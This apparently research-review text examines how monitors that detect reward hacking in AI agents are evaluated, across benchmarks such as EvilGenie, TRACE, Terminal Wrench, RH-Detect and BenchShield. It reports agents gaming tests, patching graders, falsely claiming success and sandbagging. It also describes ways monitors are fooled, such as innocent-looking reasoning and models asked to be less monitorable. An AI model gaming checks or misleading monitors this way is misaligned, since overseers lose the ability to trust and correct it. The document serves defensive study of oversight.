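The conclusion can depend on which limit a researcher uses. Fu and colleagues trained several models to describe how information in the prompt affected their answers, and compared each with its untrained version. Upper-limit scores rose in all 27 comparisons, and lower-limit scores rose in 26. On one set of logic problems, though, a small Qwen model's upper-limit score rose by 12 points while its lower-limit score fell by 6.

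Guan and colleagues guard against two ways for a monitor to score well without detecting anything. A monitor could get a high true negative rate just by recognising runs from the arm without the hint, so they calculate a separate rate for each arm and take the geometric mean. A monitor could also flag every run that mentions the hint and gives the hinted answer. To check for this, they hand-wrote test cases in which the model mentions the hint but reaches the answer independently, and their monitor rarely flagged them.

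Random variation caused a bigger problem. The researchers discarded questions on which the hint seemed to have no positive effect, but with a limited number of samples, a useless hint will appear to have a small positive effect about half the time. The monitor then has to find evidence of an influence that doesn't exist. A follow-up, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), splits the 30 runs in each arm, using 60% to decide whether the effect is large enough to keep the question and the rest to score the monitor. Using the same runs for both would tend to select questions where luck had exaggerated the effect. Bürger and colleagues instead score only cases where the estimated effect is above 8 percentage points.

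The correction changed one of the original findings. Monitorability on the test of deliberately wrong answers had appeared to fall during a long training run because the model mostly stopped giving wrong answers on purpose, and the original scoring penalized the monitor for not explaining ordinary mistakes.

### What Guan and colleagues found

Monitorability generally rose with the length of the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues found that a developer can sometimes use this by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall.

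On average, monitors that read only the actions did much worse than monitors that read only the reasoning, even though the latter did not see the final answer. Monitors that read everything generally did best. This average probably overstates how much reading the reasoning helps to catch reward hacking, because in many of the evaluations the monitor has to work out why a model gave an answer, which the model's actions rarely reveal. Other hacks, such as editing a test file, are visible in the actions. Extra text can also mislead a monitor. While monitoring their own training runs, the researchers found a few cases where text in the agent's final response had fooled the monitor. The agent seemed to have written that text to fool the model that awarded the reward.

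Guan and colleagues tested early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max at successive points in training to find out whether more reinforcement learning makes models harder to monitor. Average monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, except for a considerable dip midway through the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. Monitorability mostly followed the length of the reasoning. They concluded that training at this scale doesn't materially reduce monitorability, but noted that they had looked at only two runs.

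Later models give less reason for optimism. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, an article on the technology news site The Stack, quotes OpenAI's finding that monitors with the full context did significantly worse on Astra "across most output token lengths", so shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the amount of training is responsible.

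Guan and colleagues also checked that their evaluations could detect a decline in monitorability they had caused deliberately. They rewarded one model, about the size of o4-mini, for writing reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because its reasoning became much shorter, sometimes eventually shrinking to single filler words such as "Weasel". They penalised another model for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking. That slightly lowered the score on one of the 13 evaluations, the impossible coding tasks, so a suite without that evaluation would have shown no change. The researchers suspect the effect was small because the topics seldom came up in training.

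Guan and colleagues read the missed cases from the outcome-property evaluations. Outside Flaky-tools, every miss they found seemed to be a labelling error, often because it was unclear what counted as misbehaviour. In Flaky-tools, some cases were truly unmonitorable. The agent couldn't do the task, for instance because the researchers had removed the image that a question was about, but it claimed success and its reasoning showed no sign of the lie. They suggest that the agent doesn't need to reason in writing to tell a lie this simple.

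A simple reward hack may need just as little reasoning. Monitors can also fail when the task does require reasoning. Bürger and colleagues studied questions that a model answered correctly less than 1% of the time without a chain of thought. On a difficult medical-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers to such questions, but this influence almost never appeared in the chain of thought. The model needed the chain of thought to reach a diagnosis, but apparently not to take the patient's sex into account.

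### From a benchmark score to a list of alerts

G-mean² is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether to deploy a monitor, because it treats the two error rates symmetrically. A monitor that catches 80% of hacks with a 5% false positive rate scores 0.76, and so does one that catches 95% with a 20% false positive rate. In 1,000 runs with 10 hacks, the first monitor raises about 50 false alarms and the second about 200.

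AUC can hide a similar difference. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) describes 3,632 runs in which agents exploited flawed tasks. The researchers had GPT-5.4 score hacked runs and 2,352 legitimate runs for suspiciousness. Its AUC was 0.97 when it read the reasoning and the actions, and 0.92 when it read only the actions and their results. At a 5% false positive rate, however, removing the reasoning lowered its true positive rate from 0.82 to 0.44.

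The two measures give different results because AUC averages the true positive rate over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. Much of a monitor's AUC can come from false positive rates of 30% or 50%, where nobody would want to use it. The true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate describes how the monitor would perform in use, provided the operator can tolerate that false positive rate.

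Measuring very low false positive rates takes many honest runs. In *Terminal Wrench*, a 5% rate means wrongly flagging about 118 honest runs, but a 0.1% rate would mean wrongly flagging only two or three. By a standard statistical rule, a monitor that raises no false alarms in n independent honest runs may still have a false positive rate as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 honest runs with no false alarms.

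An operator also needs to know the monitor's precision at the expected prevalence (the share of runs that are hacks). The table shows the results for 1,000 runs when a monitor catches 80% of hacks and has a 5% false positive rate.

| Hacks in 1,000 runs | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

With 10 hacks, a reviewer reads about seven alerts for each hack found. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8% while the monitor still caught as many hacks. Benchmarks usually contain a much larger share of hacks than ordinary use does, so precision calculated on a benchmark can be far too high. Guan and colleagues expect their monitors' false positive rates to be lower on ordinary traffic than in their evaluations, but they didn't calibrate the monitors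 to check.

The calculation assumes that the monitor's error rates stay the same as prevalence changes. That may be wrong for a monitor that compares runs. Deshpande and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 detected 45% of hacks when it judged runs one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The proportion of honest runs in the group substantially affected the results. A monitor tested on evenly mixed groups could therefore do better or worse in deployment, where nearly every run in a group may be honest.

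### Exploits that nobody has labelled

A measured true positive rate covers only the hacks that the labelling method identified. Suppose a collection contains 100 labelled hacks and a monitor catches 80 of them, for a measured rate of 80%. If the collection also contains 50 hacks that the labelling method missed, and the monitor catches 5 of these, its actual true positive rate is 85 out of 150, or 57%. The measurement also counts those 5 catches as false positives.

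Researchers can test how well a monitor detects unfamiliar hacks by keeping some kinds of hack out of its training data. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 examples from eleven public datasets and withholds entire datasets from training, in six combinations. This is a harder test than withholding random examples, because a monitor can't do well by learning patterns specific to one dataset. But the withheld hacks are still ones that some researcher thought of or noticed.

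An agent may also be easier to monitor in a test than in use. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI asked models to be more or less monitorable while they worked on impossible coding tasks. The requests made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the monitor caught a smaller share of GPT-6 Astra's hacks when the model was asked to be less monitorable than when it was asked to be more monitorable. OpenAI concluded that a misaligned model could make such evaluations misleading.

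More test runs can't solve these problems. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how often the monitor catches hacks like those in the sample, but a more capable agent may find exploits that are nothing like them.

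## Tests on recorded runs: obvious and subtle exploits

The simplest way to test a monitor is to give it finished runs that researchers have already labelled. The agent can't react to the monitor, so researchers can vary one thing at a time, such as the kind of exploit or how much of the run the monitor reads. Language models used as monitors are good at detecting obvious exploits in the final code, but they do worse when the exploit resembles ordinary work. They usually also do worse when they can't read the agent's reasoning.

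### Exploits that are plain in the final code

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) took 154 hard programming-contest problems and made them easy to cheat on. The agent could read and edit every file in its folder, which held the problem, a solution file, most of the test cases and the script that ran them. The monitor was a language model that read only the problem statement and the final solution. It classed each solution as a hack, a legitimate attempt or a heuristic. A heuristic is a partial method that happens to pass many tests, such as solving small inputs correctly and returning 0 for every large one.

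Seven language models judged 308 runs by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Human reviewers had confirmed 12 of these runs as hacks. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes. GPT-5 raised one false alarm, over a legitimate solution with an adjustable parameter. Only the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did badly, missing four hacks.

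These results rest on very few hacks. Going by the published percentages, only about four occurred on problems with sound tests. A monitor that misses half of all such hacks would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. People mainly reviewed runs that a model or an automatic check had flagged, so a run with a hack that escaped every method would probably count as honest.

Most of the other hacks were on nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded test cases on four of those nine, but on only one of the other 145. GPT-5 made four errors on these problems, most of them debatable. In its two false alarms, the program computed the right answer and then printed the exact number of decimal places each test required. In the two hacks it missed, the agent had matched an incorrect test case. GPT-5 had not seen the tests, so the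 code may have looked like an honest mistake.

Held-out tests did worse than the language models at identifying hacks. Across Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were legitimate attempts that ran too slowly or didn't handle an unusual input. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every held-out test. Some of its hacks failed even the visible tests, because it had hard-coded the answers to only a few of those tests.

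The definition of a hack mattered more than the choice among the better monitors. GPT-5 classed 4.5% of Claude Code's runs as hacks, or 25.3% when heuristics are counted as hacks. Gabor and colleagues expect contest problems to be easier to monitor than large codebases. They note that a monitor METR used on GPT-5's longer and more varied tasks had a false positive rate of 4.6%, compared with 1% in their own test.

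### Exploits that depend on context

Deshpande and colleagues designed the TRACE benchmark to be harder. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote entire coding sessions, including the user's messages and the tool output, so no agent carried out the tasks. For the hacked sessions, the researchers gave the model a type of hack and told it to make the hack emerge gradually, so that a reader would have to examine several turns to find it. For the honest sessions, the model wrote proper solutions in similar settings. The sessions average 26 messages and cover 37 fields of engineering, from payment systems to firmware.

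Three software engineers independently checked whether each session was realistic, whether it contained a hack, and if so, what type. They accepted about 81% of the sessions, and rejected more of those with subjective types of hack, such as needlessly complex code. That left 268 hacked sessions and 249 honest ones. The reviewers' difficulty ratings averaged 2.5 out of 5, where 2 means a hack becomes evident within a few minutes and 3 means finding it takes about 15 minutes of analysis.

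GPT-5.2's "detection rates" of 45% for single sessions and 63% for groups are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 score for hacks and the F1 score for honest runs. They are not the share of hacks caught, although Deshpande and colleagues describe the 63% that way. On the full benchmark, a monitor that flags nothing would score about 33%, and one that flips a coin would score about 50%. A monitor that raises no false alarms would score 45% by catching about one hack in eight, and 63% by catching about 35% of them.

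The low scores seem to come mostly from missed hacks. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged sessions one at a time, it raised no false alarms but caught very few hacks. Its detection rate rose by 34 percentage points when it judged ten at a time. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of grouping, because the published instructions are to look for outliers among several sessions, which makes little sense when the monitor sees only one.

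Newer results also suggest that 45% is too low an estimate for monitors that judge one run at a time. *RH-Detect* gave Qwen 3.5 Flash, an inexpensive model, a prompt written for single runs. The model correctly classified 80% of a combined set of 517 TRACE sessions and 419 runs from a METR dataset called MALT. Even if all its mistakes were on TRACE, it would have classified 64% of those sessions correctly, which implies a macro F1 of at least 57%.

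TRACE is still a hard test. *RH-Detect* tested five models on the combined set, and four did worse on it than on the paper's other datasets. Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUC of 0.88 on the combined set and 0.98 on the others. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, had an AUC of 0.72 on TRACE alone, and training it on the other datasets raised this only to 0.74.

Deshpande and colleagues also compared exploits that are recognisable from their form with exploits that need context. The first group includes edited tests and hard-coded outputs. The second includes padding code with comments to make it look better documented, and picking up hints from file names. They scored monitors by "match rate", which reflects how well a monitor's description of a hack fits the type reviewers had assigned. The match rate was between 0.6 and 0.95 for exploits recognisable from their form, and between 0 and 0.4 for those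 that need context.

The match rate covers only hacks that the monitor had already flagged, so this gap is in naming hacks rather than noticing them. The monitors' reasoning gives some evidence that they also miss more of the hacks that need context. They often dismissed a degenerate solution (code that works but is badly built) as poor engineering. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their examples of reward hacking include changing tests and hard-coding outputs but not padding or leaked hints. However, Deshpande and colleagues found the same behaviour with a more explicit prompt.

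A monitor's verdict could also reasonably differ from some of the labels. The benchmark's list of exploits includes overlong variable names and adapting example code from the task description, which many programmers would not call cheating. Deshpande and colleagues report that people, unlike the models, performed strongly on both groups of exploits. But the comparison may favour people because the benchmark leaves out the sessions that human reviewers rejected.

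### When the monitor can't read the reasoning

In *Terminal Wrench*, agents worked on real tasks from five public benchmarks for command-line agents, all with working checks. The researchers told the agents to look for ways to pass the checks without solving the tasks as intended. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) produced 3,632 hacked runs on 331 tasks. In 2,243 of these runs, the agent wrote code that passed the tests but contained no meaningful logic. Some exploits were more elaborate, such as replacing system programs or patching Python's standard library.

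The researchers used three versions of each hacked run. The first is the original, with the agent's reasoning and actions. In the second, they rewrote the reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking but left the technical actions unchanged. The third contains only the tool calls and their results. GPT-5.4 gave each version a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

| Version of the hacked runs | AUC | True positive rate at 5% false positives | Average suspicion score |
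|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Mentions of hacking removed | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| All commentary removed | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The honest runs averaged a suspicion score of 0.18. Even without commentary, a typical hack scored far higher than that, so AUC stayed high.

The true positive rate fell faster because it counts only the hacks that score above a high threshold. The published averages imply that the threshold for 5% false positives was at least 0.76, because the original hacks averaged 0.96 even though 18% of them scored below the threshold. A hack whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.70 without the commentary still ranks above most honest runs, but the monitor no longer flags it.

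Removing mentions of hacking lowered AUC most for two types of exploit. AUC fell by 0.04 when the agent used a trivially simple method that happened to pass, and by 0.03 when it satisfied the wording of the task but not its purpose, compared with 0.02 overall. The actions in these exploits most closely resemble legitimate work, so the agent's own description was probably a larger part of the evidence. *Terminal Wrench* gives only AUC for individual types, but judging by the overall results, their true positive rates at 5% false positives probably fell by much more.

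The effect also depended on which model did the hacking. Without commentary, AUC was 0.88 for hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.95 for GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that some models' exploits are easier to recognise from actions alone. Another possible reason is that GPT-5.4, which was also the monitor, could interpret its own style of work more easily.

Two features of the experiment make the exact figures uncertain. The researchers altered only the hacked runs, so the honest runs kept their commentary. An operator without access to an agent's reasoning would lack it for honest runs too, and some honest commands may look more suspicious without an explanation, so the true positive rate at 5% false positives could be lower than 0.44. The labels came from a language model, with some manual checks, so any hacks it missed are absent from all three conditions.

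A small classifier can also do well on these runs. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes one trained on them that costs about one ten-thousandth as much per run as a language-model monitor. On a set of runs with mentions of hacking removed, it caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 71% for the language-model monitor. But its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.62 when the reasoning was removed from its input, so it depended heavily on the agent's wording. If only the hacked runs in its training data had rewritten reasoning, it may have partly learned to recognise the rewriting.

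### Reasoning that looks innocent

The agents in *Terminal Wrench* had instructions to cheat, which may have made their reasoning unusually frank. An experiment with Qwen 2.5 Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, shows how much the instructions can matter. The researchers replaced the visible tests in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, with wrong ones and counted a solution as a hack if it passed them. Claude Sonnet 4 then looked for signs of hacking in the model's reasoning, without using the code.

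When the prompt openly encouraged hard-coding, 23% of solutions were hacks and the monitor caught 94% of them. That prompt also told the model not to remark that the tests were wrong, but the model's reasoning still usually revealed the hack. Another prompt asked the model to work like a thoughtful developer and infer the expected behaviour from the examples, which presents the wrong tests as part of the specification. With that prompt, 3.7% of solutions were hacks and the monitor caught 42% of them. In separate runs without any such prompt, the monitor caught about half of the hacks.

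The 42% figure probably rests on few hacks, since one attempt at each of the 164 problems would produce about six at that rate of hacking. Some of those may not have been cheating, because a model told to learn from the examples may sincerely follow a wrong one, and its reasoning would then correctly appear to be honest analysis. The experiment better supports the narrower point that detection rates measured on openly requested hacks may greatly overstate how often monitors catch hacks that arise in other ways.

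Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Saxena, one of the *Terminal Wrench* researchers, reports that monitors often accepted an agent's sophisticated justification for a hack and did not flag the hack. On TRACE, monitors sometimes cleared a session because the user had accepted the work or the agent had been open about a flaw in its solution. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), a Science News report, describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

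The *Terminal Wrench* results suggest that a monitor can catch more hacks with innocent-looking reasoning than with none. At the 5% false positive rate, GPT-5.4 caught 62% of hacks when mentions of hacking were removed from the reasoning, but only 44% when it had no commentary at all. The rewritten reasoning may have helped by describing technical steps that were hard to follow from the commands alone. But the rewriting was meant to remove admissions of hacking, and an agent that tries to persuade the monitor could reduce detection more.

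A stronger monitor may also make better use of the reasoning. In *RH-Detect*, removing the reasoning raised the AUC of the small Qwen3.5-4B from 0.78 to 0.85 but lowered that of the more capable Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.98 to 0.95. The two models were tested on different selections of runs. The reasoning may have misled the small model, or that model may have done better because the transcripts were shorter. With the reasoning alone, both models had an AUC of only about 0.65.

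*RH-Detect* also tested a way to shorten transcripts, in which a model first quotes the most suspicious passages and a monitor then judges only those. Qwen 3.5 Flash did almost as well with quotations it had chosen itself as with full transcripts, reaching an AUC of 0.96. When GPT-5 Nano, a weaker model, chose the quotations, Qwen's AUC fell to 0.88, because even a strong monitor can't make up for evidence that the quotations leave out.

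### What requested exploits leave out

Asking agents for exploits quickly gives researchers thousands of examples, but it can't show how often agents cheat without being asked, and it doesn't reliably show which exploits they would find under training pressure. An agent that was told to cheat also has little reason to hide it from the person who told it to. The synthetic sessions in TRACE are further limited to hacks that Claude Opus 4.5 could generate and human reviewers could recognise.

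The MALT dataset (METR, 2025) contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks, and some of its reward hacks occurred without any prompting. The best monitors reached an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking, about the same as GPT-5.4 on the original *Terminal Wrench* runs. This is some evidence that monitors can also detect hacks that nobody requested. But METR found its unprompted examples through human labelling, keyword searches and investigations of unusual scores. These methods could easily have missed a hack with ordinary wording and a plausible score.

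Recorded runs also become outdated as agents change. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make advanced models monitorable are weakening. The runs in TRACE and *Terminal Wrench* come from models released by spring 2026, so monitors may do worse on newer agents than on these runs.

*Terminal Wrench* measured false positives on runs with ordinary instructions rather than on the 1,216 runs in which agents told to cheat solved the task legitimately. The monitor may therefore have partly detected that an agent was looking for loopholes, whether or not it used one. The honest runs in the comparison had also all succeeded, so the results don't show how often the monitor would mistake an honest failure for a hack.

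## Tests that mix cheating with honest failure

Agents make ordinary mistakes far more often than they cheat, and some mistakes inflate the score as much as an exploit would. Flagging every run with a suspiciously high score will overwhelm reviewers with honest failures, but excusing all of those runs will miss the cheating. Honest failures with inflated scores are therefore the hardest negatives, the runs without hacking that a monitor is most likely to flag by mistake.

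### Repairing the final state

Kezendirane designed the simulated office task so that a program could distinguish exploits from mistakes. The agent is scored on the share of listed orders marked complete, so it can raise its score by editing the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. A hidden checker measures true progress as the share of assigned orders with a correct entry.

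Kezendirane labels a run by replaying the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the simulator, undoing one kind of manipulation in the final state and recalculating the score. If the score falls, the manipulation had inflated it. The three scripted runs that each scored 1.0 with true progress of 0.5 illustrate this method, and each has six orders.

| What the agent did | Score | True progress | Repair | Score after repair |
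|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered all six orders, three of them incorrectly, and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | Nothing to undo | 1.0 |
| Entered three orders correctly and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | Clear the three unsupported marks | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Entered three orders correctly and removed the other three from the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | Put the three orders back | 3/6 = 0.5 |

The agents' final reports would mislead a monitor that read nothing else. The honest agent's report overstates the accuracy of its work, while the report from the agent that shortened its list is literally true.

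Repair works only for manipulations the designer anticipated, because the program has to know what to undo. The task must also be one that a computer can replay exactly, which rules out many tasks that involve live websites or other people. Repair also can't establish intent, so an agent that marks an order complete because it is confused gets the same label as one that does so to raise its score.

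### Small monitors and a stronger one

Kezendirane ran five preregistered studies, fixing the questions and pass marks for each before collecting the data. The first used 60 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, which was not instructed to cheat. In 14 runs the agent attempted one of the two known exploits, and in 12 of those the attempt raised its score. Another 9 runs were honest successes and 35 were honest failures, 29 of which scored above the agent's true progress. Kezendirane excluded the other two runs, in which the agent tried a different exploit. To pass, a monitor needed an AUC of at least 0.70 and could flag at most 20% of the honest failures.

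The same 8B model failed this test as a monitor with both prompts. With the first, which defined manipulation as exactly two actions, it flagged 20 of the honest failures. With the second, which defined manipulation by its effect on the score, it missed 10 of the 14 manipulation attempts. A 3B model caught 2 attempts with the first prompt and none with the second.

In the second study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite received the same inputs as the 8B monitor. With the effect-based prompt, it caught 9 of the 14 attempts and flagged 1 of the 35 honest failures and none of the successes. Its AUC was 0.80, which passed.

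With so few exploits, this is weak evidence about how good the monitor is. The 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.66 to 0.93, and the interval for the share of attempts caught runs from 39% to 84%. Gemini's low false alarm rate is more convincing. It flagged only 1 to 3 of the 35 honest failures with either prompt, whether it was given more or less evidence. Gemini was also much better at the task itself, completing 9 of 10 calibration runs honestly, compared with 2 of 10 for the 8B model. That may be why it was the better monitor, but the models also differ in size, architecture and training data.

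Gemini also did worse with extra evidence, though in a different way from the 8B monitor. When Kezendirane added a list of state changes to the action log, Gemini caught 9 attempts instead of 11 with one prompt, and 6 instead of 10 with the other. The drop is odd because the list nearly revealed the answer. For example, it included what evidence the agent had recorded before marking an order complete. The problem looks like what Anwar and colleagues call elicitation error, since the monitor had the information but misjudged it.

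The third study adjusted the task's difficulty so that the fourth could include more honest successes. In the fourth, a 3B agent submitted its work in 288 of 300 runs. The agent produced 113 honest successes and 162 honest failures but only 4 attempts at the known exploits, and only one of the failures had an inflated score. The study's main AUC therefore compares the four exploit attempts with that one failure, and Kezendirane treats it as uninformative.

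The fourth study is more useful for understanding false alarms. In 160 of the 162 honest failures, the score was below true progress because the agent had done correct work but forgotten to mark it complete. With the first prompt and the fullest evidence, the 8B monitor still flagged 48% of the failures and 35% of the successes. An inflated score can't have caused these alarms. The monitor seems to flag a lot of ordinary work, and slightly more when something has gone wrong.

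### A correct description and no flag

The fifth study repeated a test of an exploit that was not mentioned in any of the prompts. Suppose an agent has completed two of its four assigned orders, for a score of 0.50. It then adds two orders from another batch to its list and completes those. The score rises to 0.67 because four of the six listed orders are now complete, but the agent has made no further progress on its assignment.

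Gemini flagged none of the 25 scripted runs with this exploit, whichever prompt and evidence it had. By a keyword count, 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra work on orders outside the task, but it treated the runs as incomplete assignments. The first prompt ruled out flagging them because it counted only two other actions as manipulation. The second covered any action that raised the visible score without corresponding progress, but Gemini still didn't connect the extra orders to the higher score. With the second prompt and the full action log, it also flagged 7 of the 25 honest runs that Kezendirane had included for comparison, so it did worse than chance on this exploit.

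The 8B monitor did much better. With the first prompt and the full log, it flagged all 25 exploits and none of the honest runs, but every explanation claimed that the agent had removed required orders from the list, when the agent had added some. The monitor was apparently reacting to any edit of the list. A reviewer who checked an explanation against the log would find it false and might well dismiss a correct alert.

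The 25 exploit runs all follow one script, so they are closer to one repeated example than to 25 different ones. The honest runs also had a larger score gap than the exploit runs (0.5 against 0.17), so the comparison is less exact than in the first two studies.

On the known exploits, two simple rules beat every model. One flags an unfinished order that the agent has removed from its list, and the other flags an order marked complete without supporting evidence. In the first study, they caught all 14 attempts and wrongly flagged one honest failure. They were almost certain to do well because the labels use the same two definitions. The rules are easy to run and reliable when a developer can describe an exploit this precisely. However, they caught none of the 25 runs with the added orders, and combining them with Gemini would not have helped.

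### When researchers count the whole gap as hacking

Some benchmarks measure reward hacking by the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests, without determining how the agent got those scores. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, and a hidden test would do both in the same query.

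The specification already requires the combinations, and a reference solution passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of reference code. Among those with more than 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, from a program that passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap, which a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though the relationship was loose (R² = 0.21).

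Larger programs are also harder to write well, so honest failure could produce the same trend. Building database features separately and never getting them to share data is a common design mistake. Kezendirane points out that *SpecBench* counts the whole gap as hacking, even though it reports that deliberate exploits are rare and that most of the gap comes from features that fail to work together. Zhao and colleagues also found smaller gaps in more capable models, which could be better at designing large programs. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. An agent that keeps fixing whatever failures the visible tests show could get this result without trying to cheat.

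At least one of the programs, a 2,900-line "compiler", was plainly an exploit. It looked up memorised test inputs in a table and returned the stored results. A monitor that read the code would probably detect this. But if a researcher used the gap to label runs, the monitor would be scored as wrong for correctly clearing the many programs with honest design mistakes.

Kezendirane summarises a 2026 study by Laksh Advani of agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task, as the state of the environment showed. Language models that judged these runs had an AUC of at most 0.65 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another. They relied on cues such as a confident closing message or a large number of actions, and neglected verified changes to the environment. Simple statistical classifiers did better. An agent may make a false claim by mistake, so these claims aren't necessarily reward hacking. But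 the judges assessed the agent's account of its work instead of the work itself, and that mistake would matter just as much for detecting hacks.

### Evidence from the host machine

Zheng and colleagues built BenchShield to tell apart runs like those in the telecom task, where an honest run and a copied one earned the same reward.

BenchShield compares the host-side logs with what the task allows. Fixed rules are enough for some violations. Others need judgement, as the telecom download did, so BenchShield gives a language model only the relevant evidence. It then returns one of four verdicts: the run was clean, the task was exploitable but the agent didn't exploit it, the agent broke the rules, or the evidence is inconclusive.

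Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 runs from tasks where inspecting the task files beforehand could not settle what the agent had done.

| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, in a clean setting | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, with an exploit available | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The 96% accuracy covers only the 126 runs that received a definite verdict, of which 121 were classified correctly. Counting the 18 inconclusive runs as errors lowers it to 84%. No exploit passed as a clean run, and the two wrong verdicts on exploits still flagged the task as exploitable.

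The test of BenchShield is probably weak evidence of how it handles honest failure. The honest runs in a clean setting executed each task's reference solution. Agents in the other honest runs received guidance drawn from that solution, so they would have made fewer mistakes than an unaided agent. BenchShield could do very well on these runs and still mistake a serious blunder for an exploit.

The transcript-only detector, which was 36% accurate, was a language model that received the task description and the final result along with the transcript. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the other runs.

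### AI auditors on METR's runs

Monitors that read transcripts have done far better in other tests. When METR tested monitors on its MALT dataset in 2025, the best ones caught about 80% to 90% of misbehaving runs at a 5% false positive rate. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the tests, using a prompt close to METR's, with two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs.

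At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news article that appears to describe the same study, reports detection rates of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of alerts would be real. A monitor that catches 98% of hacks with a 5% false positive rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of runs were hacks.

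Some of the hacks in MALT are easy to identify. In one, o3 had to build a system for solving programming-contest problems in Rust. It discovered that its code shared a software library with the grader, and it changed the scoring function to pass every submission. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now accept anything. All the auditors agreed with the human reviewers about this run but missed some subtler cases.

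Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't good enough where an operator must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An operator can make such an estimate by correcting the share of flagged runs for the monitor's known error rates:

estimated share of hacks = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

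If the monitor flags 8% of runs, catches 98% of hacks and has a 5% false positive rate, the estimated share of runs that are hacks is 0.03/0.93, or about 3.2%. This estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate when hacks are rare. If the operator's agents fail honestly more often than those in the test data, and this raises the false positive rate to 7%, the same 8% flag rate implies that only about 1.1% of runs are hacks. Operators who want to estimate how common hacks are should therefore measure the monitor's false positive rate on their own agents' honest failures.

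### Why the transcript results differ so much

A weak monitor probably doesn't explain the 36%. Zheng and colleagues report using Claude Opus 5 with high reasoning effort for every model call in their evaluation. In *RH-Detect*, the much cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash classified 93% of 5,021 examples correctly, with a false positive rate of 3.5%.

Differences between the runs explain some of the difference in results. About four-fifths of the *RH-Detect* examples come from datasets without long, tool-using sessions, and the researchers left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). On the two datasets that contain such sessions, MALT and TRACE, the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Zheng and colleagues used only agent sessions,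 from benchmarks where many exploits involve hidden files or the scoring system. *RH-Detect* has at most 43 examples in its category for manipulating the evaluation environment, and the four strongest models were least accurate on those, at 54% to 72%, which is still well above 36%.

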